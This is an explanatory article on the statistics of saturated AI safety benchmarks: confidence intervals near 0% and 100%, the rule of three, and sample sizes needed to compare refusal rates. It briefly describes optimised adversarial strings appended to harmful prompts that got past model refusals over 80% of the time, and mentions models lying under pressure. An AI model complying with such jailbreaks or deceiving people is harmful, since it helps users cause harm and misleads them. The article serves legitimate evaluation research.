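# Telling real progress from noise and overfitting on saturated AI safety benchmarks

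## What safety benchmarks measure and what saturation means

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use it to measure how often a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) does something unwanted, or whether it has a hazardous ability. Developers publish the scores when they release a model and cite them as evidence that the release is safe. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to the maximum and within a point or so of one another, as they now do on many safety benchmarks. When a new model moves from 98% to 99% on such a test, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the model is safer, the gain is due to chance, or the model was fitted to that particular test.

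Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They point out that capability tests measure how well a model performs, while safety tests measure its potential for harm, so a more capable model can be less safe. They also found that 79% of the benchmarks measure safety only as a pass or fail rate. The result is typically a single figure without a confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%.

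### Refusal, honesty and dangerous capability

Refusal tests consist of harmful requests, and a model passes a prompt by declining to help. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, has 520 short instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud and weapons. HarmBench followed in 2024, and *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses HarmBench's 400 text-only items. StrongREJECT is another set of forbidden requests, with a scale for rating how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. Some papers report the refusal rate and others report the failure rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model answers, so a 99% refusal rate is the same result as a 1% failure rate.

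AdvBench's plain prompts were nearly saturated from the start. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such prompt sets, the safety-trained models of 2023 already refused them almost every time. When Zou and colleagues appended strings of text found by an optimisation procedure, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time, even on models other than those used to find the strings. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on the plain prompts and still have a very weak defence against modified ones.

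A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a refusal test but is useless, so benchmarks also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) does this with 250 safe prompts that use alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Both sets are needed because ranking the tested models on either one alone would have put a bad model first. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral's 7B model, without safety instructions, fully refused only two of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe requests. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones.

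Developers now tend to report results for both benign and harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the standard example of an honesty test, has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model tested in the paper answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100% for truthfulness. *TruthfulQA* therefore also measures informativeness.

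In January 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin introduced a two-option version of the test in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, partly because the older multiple-choice format allowed shortcuts that might inflate scores. They judged that the strongest model they tried was probably close to human level. They add that a score depends on background knowledge as well as a disposition to tell the truth. If every developer had instilled that disposition, most of the remaining differences between models would be differences in knowledge. MASK, a newer test that also appears in Anthropic's card, is designed to separate the two by comparing what a model asserts under pressure with what it answers when asked neutrally. It measures the rate of lying, so lower scores are better.

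On dangerous-capability tests, a high score is the worrying result. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around the start of 2025, describes how developers used such tests to argue that a model that cannot do well on a biology quiz can hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting faulty laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Once models score near the maximum, developers can no longer use the test to argue that the models lack dangerous abilities, but the scores don't show that the models are dangerous. Anthropic's September card reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a company risk threshold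 on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test "appears saturated" and partly because its human targets were simulated.

### A score as an estimate

In all three families, the prompts are a small sample of those their writers could have written. Another 400 harmful requests, written by the same people in the same way, would have produced a slightly different score. The published score is therefore an estimate of the model's pass rate on an unlimited number of such prompts, and the standard error is the typical difference between the estimate and that rate.

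It follows from a short calculation. Let p be the model's true pass rate, and mark each prompt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With probability p the mark lies 1 − p above the average, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below. The average squared distance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If the prompts are independent, these squared distances add up over n prompts to n·p(1 − p) for the total number of passes. Turning the total into a rate means dividing by n, which divides the squared distance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root brings this back to ordinary units:

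standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In practice, evaluators use the observed score in place of p. A model that scores 99% on HarmBench's 400 prompts has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, or two prompts, compared with 2.5 points for a model that scores 50%. For a 99% score, the standard error is 0.6 points on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest and 0.4 points on AdvBench's 520 prompts. When two models are scored on separate samples of prompts, the squared standard error of the difference is the sum of their squared standard errors. Scores of 99% and 98% on 400 prompts each therefore differ by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.86 points. The formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that passes every prompt, which cannot be right for a finite test. It also usually gives too small a value when many prompts are variants of one another or when the grader makes mistakes.

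A benchmark score also doesn't measure how often a model gives unsafe answers in real use. Nobody draws harmful prompts at random from real use, so the score estimates a rate for a hypothetical population of similar prompts. Yu and colleagues illustrate the gap with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts and 95.1% of the hate prompts in one benchmark. After weighting by how often each kind of request appears in real conversations, they estimate about 1 unsafe answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate.

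Errors in the reference answers also make the top of the scale uncertain. If 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97%, and a model that scores 99% must be matching some of the wrong answers. When Lin and colleagues had outside researchers check their benchmark, one disagreed with 7% of a sample of the reference answers, and another gave answers of which they marked 6% false. They suspect that some of the mistakes were the checkers' own, so the real error rate is probably lower, but even a third of it would exceed the score differences between models at the ceiling. Refusal tests have a similar weakness, since a harmless request mislabelled as harmful penalises a model that sensibly answers it. AdvBench's creators assigned its harm labels themselves and reported no measure of agreement between labellers.

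### Saturation and how to measure it

For years "saturated" was a loose word for "close to 100%" or "as good as people". Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give it a statistical meaning: a benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. Two conditions have to hold. The top models' scores must be statistically alike, and they must lie near the highest level that any model has reached on the test. If only the similarity holds, the authors speak of stagnation. The models may then be stuck at a level that a new method will break through, or the test may be too noisy to separate them. Human performance plays no part in the definition, because models can all exceed it and still differ from one another. (A narrower usage exists for single questions: *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts an item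 as saturated when the strongest reference models all solve it.)

To put a number on saturation they take the scores of the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, s₁ and s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Values from 0.7 count as high saturation and values from 0.9 as very high. The standard error is unusual because, by default, it replaces the number of prompts n with an effective size of √n, so 400 prompts count as 20. This is meant to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the comparison, and was not derived from any measurement of how much the prompts overlap.

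That choice can change the result substantially. Suppose the first model scores 99% and the fifth 98% on 400 prompts. If the calculation uses 20 effective prompts, the standard error of the gap is 3.8 points, R is 0.26 and S is 0.93 ("very high"). If it uses all 400, the standard error is 0.86 points, R is 1.16 and S is 0.26 ("low"). The table shows the same calculation for three benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues discuss, with the last column calculated here from their figures.

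| Benchmark | Prompts | Gap, first to fifth | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 400 | 1.0 point | 0.93 (very high) | 0.26 (low) |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (borderline high) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |

The labels can mislead even with the full n. A gap is significant at the usual 95% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, and S is then no higher than 0.02. In the worked example the gap is 1.16 standard errors, so the models are statistically indistinguishable even though the index labels saturation "low". LiveBench has a different problem, because its leaders cluster at about 79%, which the paper itself calls stagnation, yet it gets one of the highest index values. The index uses the best observed score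 as the ceiling, so in effect it tests only whether the leaders' scores are similar.

With the index's default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study were classed as highly or very highly saturated. When the study's sensitivity check replaced √n with n, the ranking of benchmarks stayed largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The count of 29 therefore applies only to the default setting, while the ranking is less sensitive to this choice. Most of the 60 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or coding. TruthfulQA and AIR-Bench, a refusal test, are among the few that measure safety directly.

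Of the benchmark properties examined, age was the main correlate of saturation. The share of saturated tests rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats it as suggestive rather than as a general law. In a joint regression, age and test size had the most consistent associations with the saturation index, S. The association with size partly follows from how S is calculated, since a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers S for any given gap.

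The study's most quoted negative result is that benchmarks with private test data were no less saturated than public ones. The study warns against relying on hidden data as a long-term defence. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Changing one of them from saturated to unsaturated would lower that group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a large effect. The result also doesn't show whether private data prevent overfitting, since a benchmark can saturate because models have mastered the task.

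### Why scores near the ceiling say little

Scores near 100% are less informative, even though their standard error is smaller (0.5 points, down from 2.5, in the HarmBench example). *A benchmark is a sensor*, a May 2026 post by Ihle and Bynke, explains this by treating a benchmark as a sensor that responds to a limited range of ability. The test cannot separate weak models from very weak ones if every task is too hard for them, or strong models from very strong ones if every task is too easy.

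Ihle and Bynke base their calculation on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks to place models on one scale. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that links a model's position on the scale to its expected score. The curve is steepest in the middle and almost flat at the top, so near the ceiling a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score. Dividing the noise in the score by the slope of the curve gives the uncertainty in ability. On one hard mathematics benchmark, they find that a score of 50% locates a model to within 0.75 index points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within 4.

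They warn that the model assumes equal noise everywhere, whereas real scores vary less near 0% and 100%. The standard error formula allows a rough correction. The slope of such a curve is proportional to p(1 − p), and the noise from sampling prompts is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the noise by the slope shows that the uncertainty in ability is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). It is 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, and 5 times as large at 99%. A test on which models score 99% therefore needs about 25 times as many prompts for the same precision as one on which they score 50%. For refusal, the curve is more of an analogy, because the underlying quantity is resistance to harmful requests instead of ability. But AdvBench shows the same flattening, since the models that refused nearly all its plain prompts complied when given the optimised strings.

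### Three readings of a small gain

Suppose a new model fails four prompts on a 400-prompt refusal test, scoring 99%, and its predecessor failed eight, scoring 98%. If the change is real progress, the failure rate has halved, which could matter a good deal to a service that handles millions of requests. The new model would also tend to do better on another 400 prompts of the same kind. If the change is noise, the two models have the same true failure rate, and the older one is as likely to do better on new prompts.

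Overfitting is harder to catch than noise because the gain persists when someone repeats the test. The new model does pass more of these 400 prompts, but its advantage shrinks or disappears on new prompts of the same kind. This can happen through contamination, when the test questions or close copies of them enter the training data. It can also happen without any leak, when developers choose among candidate models by their scores on the same test. Sampling more answers to the old prompts helps against noise but not overfitting. A one-point gain may also combine real improvement, luck and familiarity with the test.

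## Confidence intervals near 0% and 100%, and what zero failures show

The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For a model that fails 4 of 400 prompts, the failure rate is 1%, the standard error is 0.497 points, and the interval runs from 0.02% to 1.98%. With three failures, the lower end falls to −0.1%, which is impossible. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, even though 400 prompts can't prove that the model never fails.

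These oddities arise because the formula estimates the standard error from the observed score. A sample with unusually few failures therefore gives both a failure rate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%. About 9% of 400-prompt samples will contain one failure or none, and for all of these the textbook interval ends below 1%. Another 0.3% of samples contain so many failures that the interval starts above 1%. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate in only 90.7% of samples, a percentage called its coverage, and nearly every miss makes the model look safer than it is. At a true rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of samples contain no failures, and coverage is only 33%.

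### Three better intervals

E. B. Wilson published the most widely recommended replacement in 1927. It keeps the 1.96 but, as Thulin explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), it uses the standard error that each candidate true rate would imply, instead of the one implied by the observed score. Take a candidate rate of 2.2%. If that were the true rate, the standard error on 400 prompts would be 0.73 points, and an observed 1% would be 1.6 standard errors away, so 2.2% stays in the interval. The textbook method uses the smaller standard error of 0.497 points, puts 2.2% at 2.4 standard errors away and excludes it. Solving for the two rates that lie exactly 1.96 standard errors from the observed one gives, for k failures in n prompts and z = 1.96:

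Wilson interval = (k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For 4 failures in 400 this is (5.92 ± 4.35)/403.84, or 0.39% to 2.54%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the formula as adding about four imaginary observations, half passes and half failures. This moves the centre of the interval towards 50% and stops the width from reaching zero. The Agresti-Coull interval, which Anglin prefers for its simplicity, actually adds two passes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula.

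The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, calculates the probability of each failure count directly, without a normal approximation. Its upper end, 2.54%, is the true rate at which 4 or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end, 0.27%, is the rate at which 4 or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Whatever the true rate is, the method produces an interval that contains it at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

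A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the distribution after the test is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution, here 0.41% to 2.53%. If the prior is accepted, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. The same can't be said of an ordinary 95% confidence interval, because its 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate over many repetitions.

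The table compares the four methods on a 400-prompt test. The coverage figures are exact calculations that assume independent prompts.

| Method | 4 failures | 0 failures | Coverage at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.02% to 1.98% | 0% to 0% | 90.7% | 86.4% | 33.0% |
| Wilson | 0.39% to 2.54% | 0% to 0.95% | 93.2% | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.27% to 2.54% | 0% to 0.92% | 96.1% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
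| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.41% to 2.53% | 0.01% to 0.92% | 93.2% | 94.8% | 93.9% |

Failure counts are whole numbers, so no method can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate, as *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) points out. Some methods have coverage close to 95% on average, while others never fall below 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) measured average and worst-case coverage on simulated pass-or-fail tests of up to 100 prompts, with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. Wilson intervals covered the true rate 95.3% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst setting. Clopper-Pearson averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95%, but its intervals were about 10% wider. The textbook interval averaged 82.6%, with a worst case of 16.6%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the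 observed results, did no better, because resampling a perfect score can only produce perfect scores.

Wilson is therefore a sensible default for reporting a score. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how language models respond when a user may need protecting, used it because many of its results were 0 or 30 out of 30. For 0 out of 30, Wilson gives a range of 0% to 11.4%. Clopper-Pearson suits a claim that has to hold in the worst case, such as an upper limit on how often a model helps with a dangerous request. The Bayesian method is most useful when the analysis is more complicated than a single rate, for example when prompts come in related groups, or when good earlier evidence is available for the prior.

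### When the textbook formula is good enough

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook interval for language model evaluations in general. Miller justifies this with the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, whatever the individual scores look like. The theorem requires "a large number of questions", and Miller's main example is a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. At a score of 65.5% on that test, the textbook and Wilson intervals both run from 64.2% to 66.8%.

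Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many newer benchmarks are much smaller, because expert-written questions are expensive. On a 20-question test of tool use, they show that some textbook intervals extend past 100% or have zero width. They also drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0% and 100%, and simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size.

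The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all possible pass rates, so it understates the problem for saturated safety benchmarks. Their pass rates sit near 0% or 100%, and only about 2% of the simulated models had a true rate within a point of either. The 33% in the table above comes from a test four times as large. In Anglin's simulations, coverage also fell, sometimes to 60% or below, for high pass rates on fewer than 50 items.

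Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook method works with thousands of questions, and they decline to name a minimum number because it depends on the case. Near the ceiling, it depends mainly on the expected number of failures. On a 2,000-prompt refusal test, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% will fail only about two prompts. The textbook interval then has about 86% coverage, the same as for a 0.5% failure rate on 400 prompts. Miller's advice is sound for a test with hundreds of failures and hundreds of passes, but Bowyer and colleagues are right about refusal tests with only a handful of failures. They also find that their alternatives perform no worse than the textbook method on large tests.

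They also tested the main objection to Bayesian intervals, that the prior is arbitrary. Under a uniform prior, a 50% failure rate is as plausible as 0.5%, which is unrealistic for a current safety-trained model. When nearly all the simulated models were good, the intervals from this prior were too wide on small tests, but the problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

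A perfect score is common on a saturated refusal test, and it has a particularly simple interval. If a model fails each prompt independently with probability p, the chance that it passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. The equation then becomes np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For zero failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, and the rule of three gives 0.58%. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error lies on the upper side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval in the table puts only 2.5% on that side, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7 and raises the AdvBench bound to 0.71%.

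Medical researchers have used the rule for decades to put an upper bound on the risk of side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators now call for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review clinical trials, warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to the grader, the program that marks the model's answers. If it notices only half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the true failure rate after zero recorded failures on AdvBench is about 1.15%, twice the stated bound.

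### How much evidence a clean result provides

A perfect score makes failure rates above the upper bound implausible, but the bound doesn't measure how much the score should change anyone's beliefs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, addresses this by comparing the hypothesis that the model fails at some rate p with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

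On AdvBench, a model with a 1% failure rate has a 0.5% chance of showing no failures, and a model with a 0.5% failure rate has a 7.4% chance. Zero failures are therefore 13.7 times as likely from the safer model, and someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should now give the 1% rate a probability of about 7%. For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of zero failures are 59.4% and 77.1%, a ratio of only 1.3. Starting from even odds again, the 0.1% rate would still have a probability of 44%.

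| Failure rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Times likelier at half that rate | Prompts needed to cut the chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.30 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 29,956 | 46,049 |

This pattern arises because 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a 1% failure rate, so seeing none is surprising. At 0.01%, they should produce about 0.05, so almost any reasonably safe model would get a clean result. Testing for a failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many prompts. Using half the rate as the comparison makes little difference here. Even when comparing a model that never fails with one that fails 0.1% of the time, a clean AdvBench result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.7.

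The shift needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator who starts from even odds considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The odds must therefore shift by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The first number is practical, and the last is close to 100,000, which Kaur takes as the most prompts anyone could feasibly run. At that limit, even a test with no failures cannot shift the odds by a factor of two for failure rates below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. It is unknown whether the worst harms, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, are that rare.

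Kaur uses these results to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks, and reports that at a 1% failure rate, a clean AdvBench result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because the riskier model should fail about five times at that rate, so a single failure is also weaker evidence for the safer model. At 0.1%, a single failure instead favors the riskier model, by a factor of 1.54, and is stronger evidence than a clean result, which favors the safer model by a factor of 1.3.

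A more probing test can provide evidence that a longer list of prompts cannot. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a team of attackers who would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed attempts together would multiply those odds by less than eight. A useful test therefore needs a low success rate against safe models as well as a high one against unsafe models, but evaluators seldom measure either rate. The whole campaign counts as one trial however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt depends on the answers to the earlier ones.

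### Which prompts the bound covers

The 0.57% bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as AdvBench's, unless there is some reason to expect the model to respond similarly to other kinds. A model that refuses all 520 plain requests gets this bound even if it complies with most of them once an attacker appends one of Zou and colleagues' optimised strings.

Kaur also compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, where higher means more alike, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 against one another but 0.057 against the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which they were never meant to do. It matters more whether they resemble requests from people trying to cause harm, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

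It also matters whether failures are counted per prompt or per answer. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The published figures therefore don't give the failure rate per answer, which is the relevant rate for a user who receives one answer.

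### What error bars should show

Developers who put error bars on their charts mostly draw them one standard error either side of the score. In the post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo objects that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, while readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to. Suppose one model fails 4 of 400 prompts and another fails 10 of a separate 400. The one-standard-error bars on their pass rates run from 98.5% to 99.5% and from 96.7% to 98.3%, and do not overlap. The 95% Wilson intervals, 97.5% to 99.6% and 95.5% to 98.6%, overlap by more than a point. The difference between the two pass rates is 1.6 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

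Arawjo found that Google DeepMind reported standard errors for a mathematics system, while the data company Scale AI published a "±" figure without explaining it. Anthropic stated that its error bars came from bootstrap sampling but not whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. Arawjo had seen 95% intervals only in a report by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

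Miller recommends printing the standard error in brackets below each score. For most benchmarks this is enough, because a reader can multiply it by 1.96 to get the margin on each side of a 95% interval. Near 100%, this gives the faulty textbook interval, which has zero width for a perfect score. A chart of refusal scores should therefore show 95% Wilson intervals, which are longer on the side away from 100%, and label them as such. Publishing the counts, such as 4 failures in 400, is better still, because a reader can calculate any of the intervals from them.

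Even when 95% confidence intervals are correct, whether they overlap is a poor guide to whether two models differ. Arawjo notes that when two intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, meaning that equally good models would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.6% of the time. A difference can therefore be statistically significant even if the intervals overlap slightly.

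## How many prompts it takes to show that one model is safer

A test is more likely to show that a new model is safer than an old one when the gap between their true failure rates is larger and when the test has more prompts. Power is the probability that a test with a given number of prompts detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equally safe models. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test detects with the chosen power. The test can also detect smaller differences, but less often.

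### The formula for two failure rates

Suppose the old model fails at a true rate p₁, the new one fails at a lower rate p₂, and each answers its own sample of n prompts. The standard error of the gap between their observed rates is √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n). A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, treats the gap as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true one, and it clears that threshold 80% of the time if the true gap lies 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. The true gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives the number of prompts per model:

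n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a failure rate that falls from 1% to 0.5%, the sum of the two products is 0.014875 and the squared gap is 0.000025. Their ratio is 595, and multiplying by 7.85 (the square of 2.80) gives about 4,670 prompts per model. A one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, has a threshold of 1.645 standard errors and requires about 3,680 prompts per model. The smaller number is valid only if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the results and would treat a deterioration the same as no change.

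The rarer the failures, the more prompts it takes to show that a developer has halved them:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Prompts per model (two-sided, 80% power) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,050 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,900 |

Existing benchmarks are far smaller than the second row requires. Kaur simulated one-sided tests of a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% and found a power of 22.6% for AdvBench, 18.7% for HarmBench and 14.9% for the 250 safe prompts of XSTest. The largest of the eight suites, with 2,100 prompts, reached only 59.3%. These figures depend on the number of prompts and on Kaur's assumption that the two models answer separate samples of prompts. Kaur also assumed a 1% failure rate for every suite, although XSTest measures over-refusal and most of the others do not. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites had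 adequate power.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Both models usually answer the same prompts. Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance of the scores, which is positive when the models tend to do badly on the same prompts. In Miller's fictional example, two models each have a standard error of 0.7 points on a mathematics test. Treating their scores as independent gives a standard error of 1 point for the difference. The scores have a correlation of 0.5, so the paired standard error is 0.7 points, and this gain in precision requires no extra prompts.

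With pass-or-fail marks, two models' results differ only on prompts that exactly one of them fails, which are called discordant. A test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 uses only these prompts, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to detect whether a language model has deteriorated. If the two models are equally safe, a discordant prompt is as likely to be a failure of the old model as of the new one. Let b be the number of prompts that only the old model fails and c the smaller number that only the new model fails. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of c heads or fewer in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

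Suppose model A fails 10 of AdvBench's 520 prompts and model B fails 5. The totals alone don't determine the p-value, because it also depends on how many failures the models share:

| Shared failures | Failed only by A | Failed only by B | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.0625 |

If the models share four failures, seven prompts are discordant, meaning that only one model fails them. The chance of at most one head in seven fair coin tosses is 8 in 128, which doubles to a two-sided p-value of 0.125. Although model B fails half as many prompts as model A, the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, however many failures they share.

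### At least six discordant prompts

The last row of the table shows the most favourable pattern for five discordant prompts. If all k discordant prompts favour the same model, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. A significant result therefore takes at least six discordant prompts. If the new model also fails one prompt that the old model passes, the old model must fail eight that the new one passes. That number rises to 10 if the new model fails two such prompts, and to 12 if it fails three.

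It follows that if the old model fails five prompts or fewer, no successor can do significantly better, even one that never fails. On a saturated test this happens well below a perfect score:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Old model's score with five failures | Smallest gap that can be significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 99.0% | 1.15 points |
| HarmBench | 400 | 98.75% | 1.5 points |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 250 | 98.0% | 2.4 points |

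The model in the first section went from eight failures on 400 prompts to four. Its strongest possible result is a 4 to 0 split (p = 0.125), which requires all four remaining failures to be among the original eight. The table also implies that if the true improvement on AdvBench is half a percentage point, any statistically significant result must overstate it by more than a factor of two.

Six discordant prompts are the minimum for significance, which is different from the number needed for good power. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of a Spanish-language test about Mexican regulations, makes this distinction for a set of 98 questions, where six discordant answers amount to 6.1 points. A smaller true difference could still produce six discordant answers in another sample, and a larger one could produce fewer. On AdvBench, a model with a 1% failure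 rate has only a 42% chance of failing at least six prompts, the minimum needed to show that a perfect successor is better.

A researcher can lower the limit by changing the version of the test. McNemar's original normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.046 for a split of 4 to 0, while the exact test gives 0.125. An intermediate version, called mid-p, counts the observed outcome at half weight and makes 5 to 0 significant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found in simulations that the exact test had about 3 points less power than the other two, and that all three had false-positive rates close to 5%. But those simulations used 500 prompts and pass rates from 50% to 90%, which produce plenty of discordant prompts. If two equally safe models disagree on exactly five prompts, all five go the same way 6.25% of the time, so the mid-p test gives too many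 false positives in that case. The exact test is the better default near the ceiling, and the evaluator should always choose the version beforehand. The choice can matter even on large tests, as in Kotawala's example of two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, where the approximate p-value was 0.049 and the exact one 0.054.

### How much pairing saves

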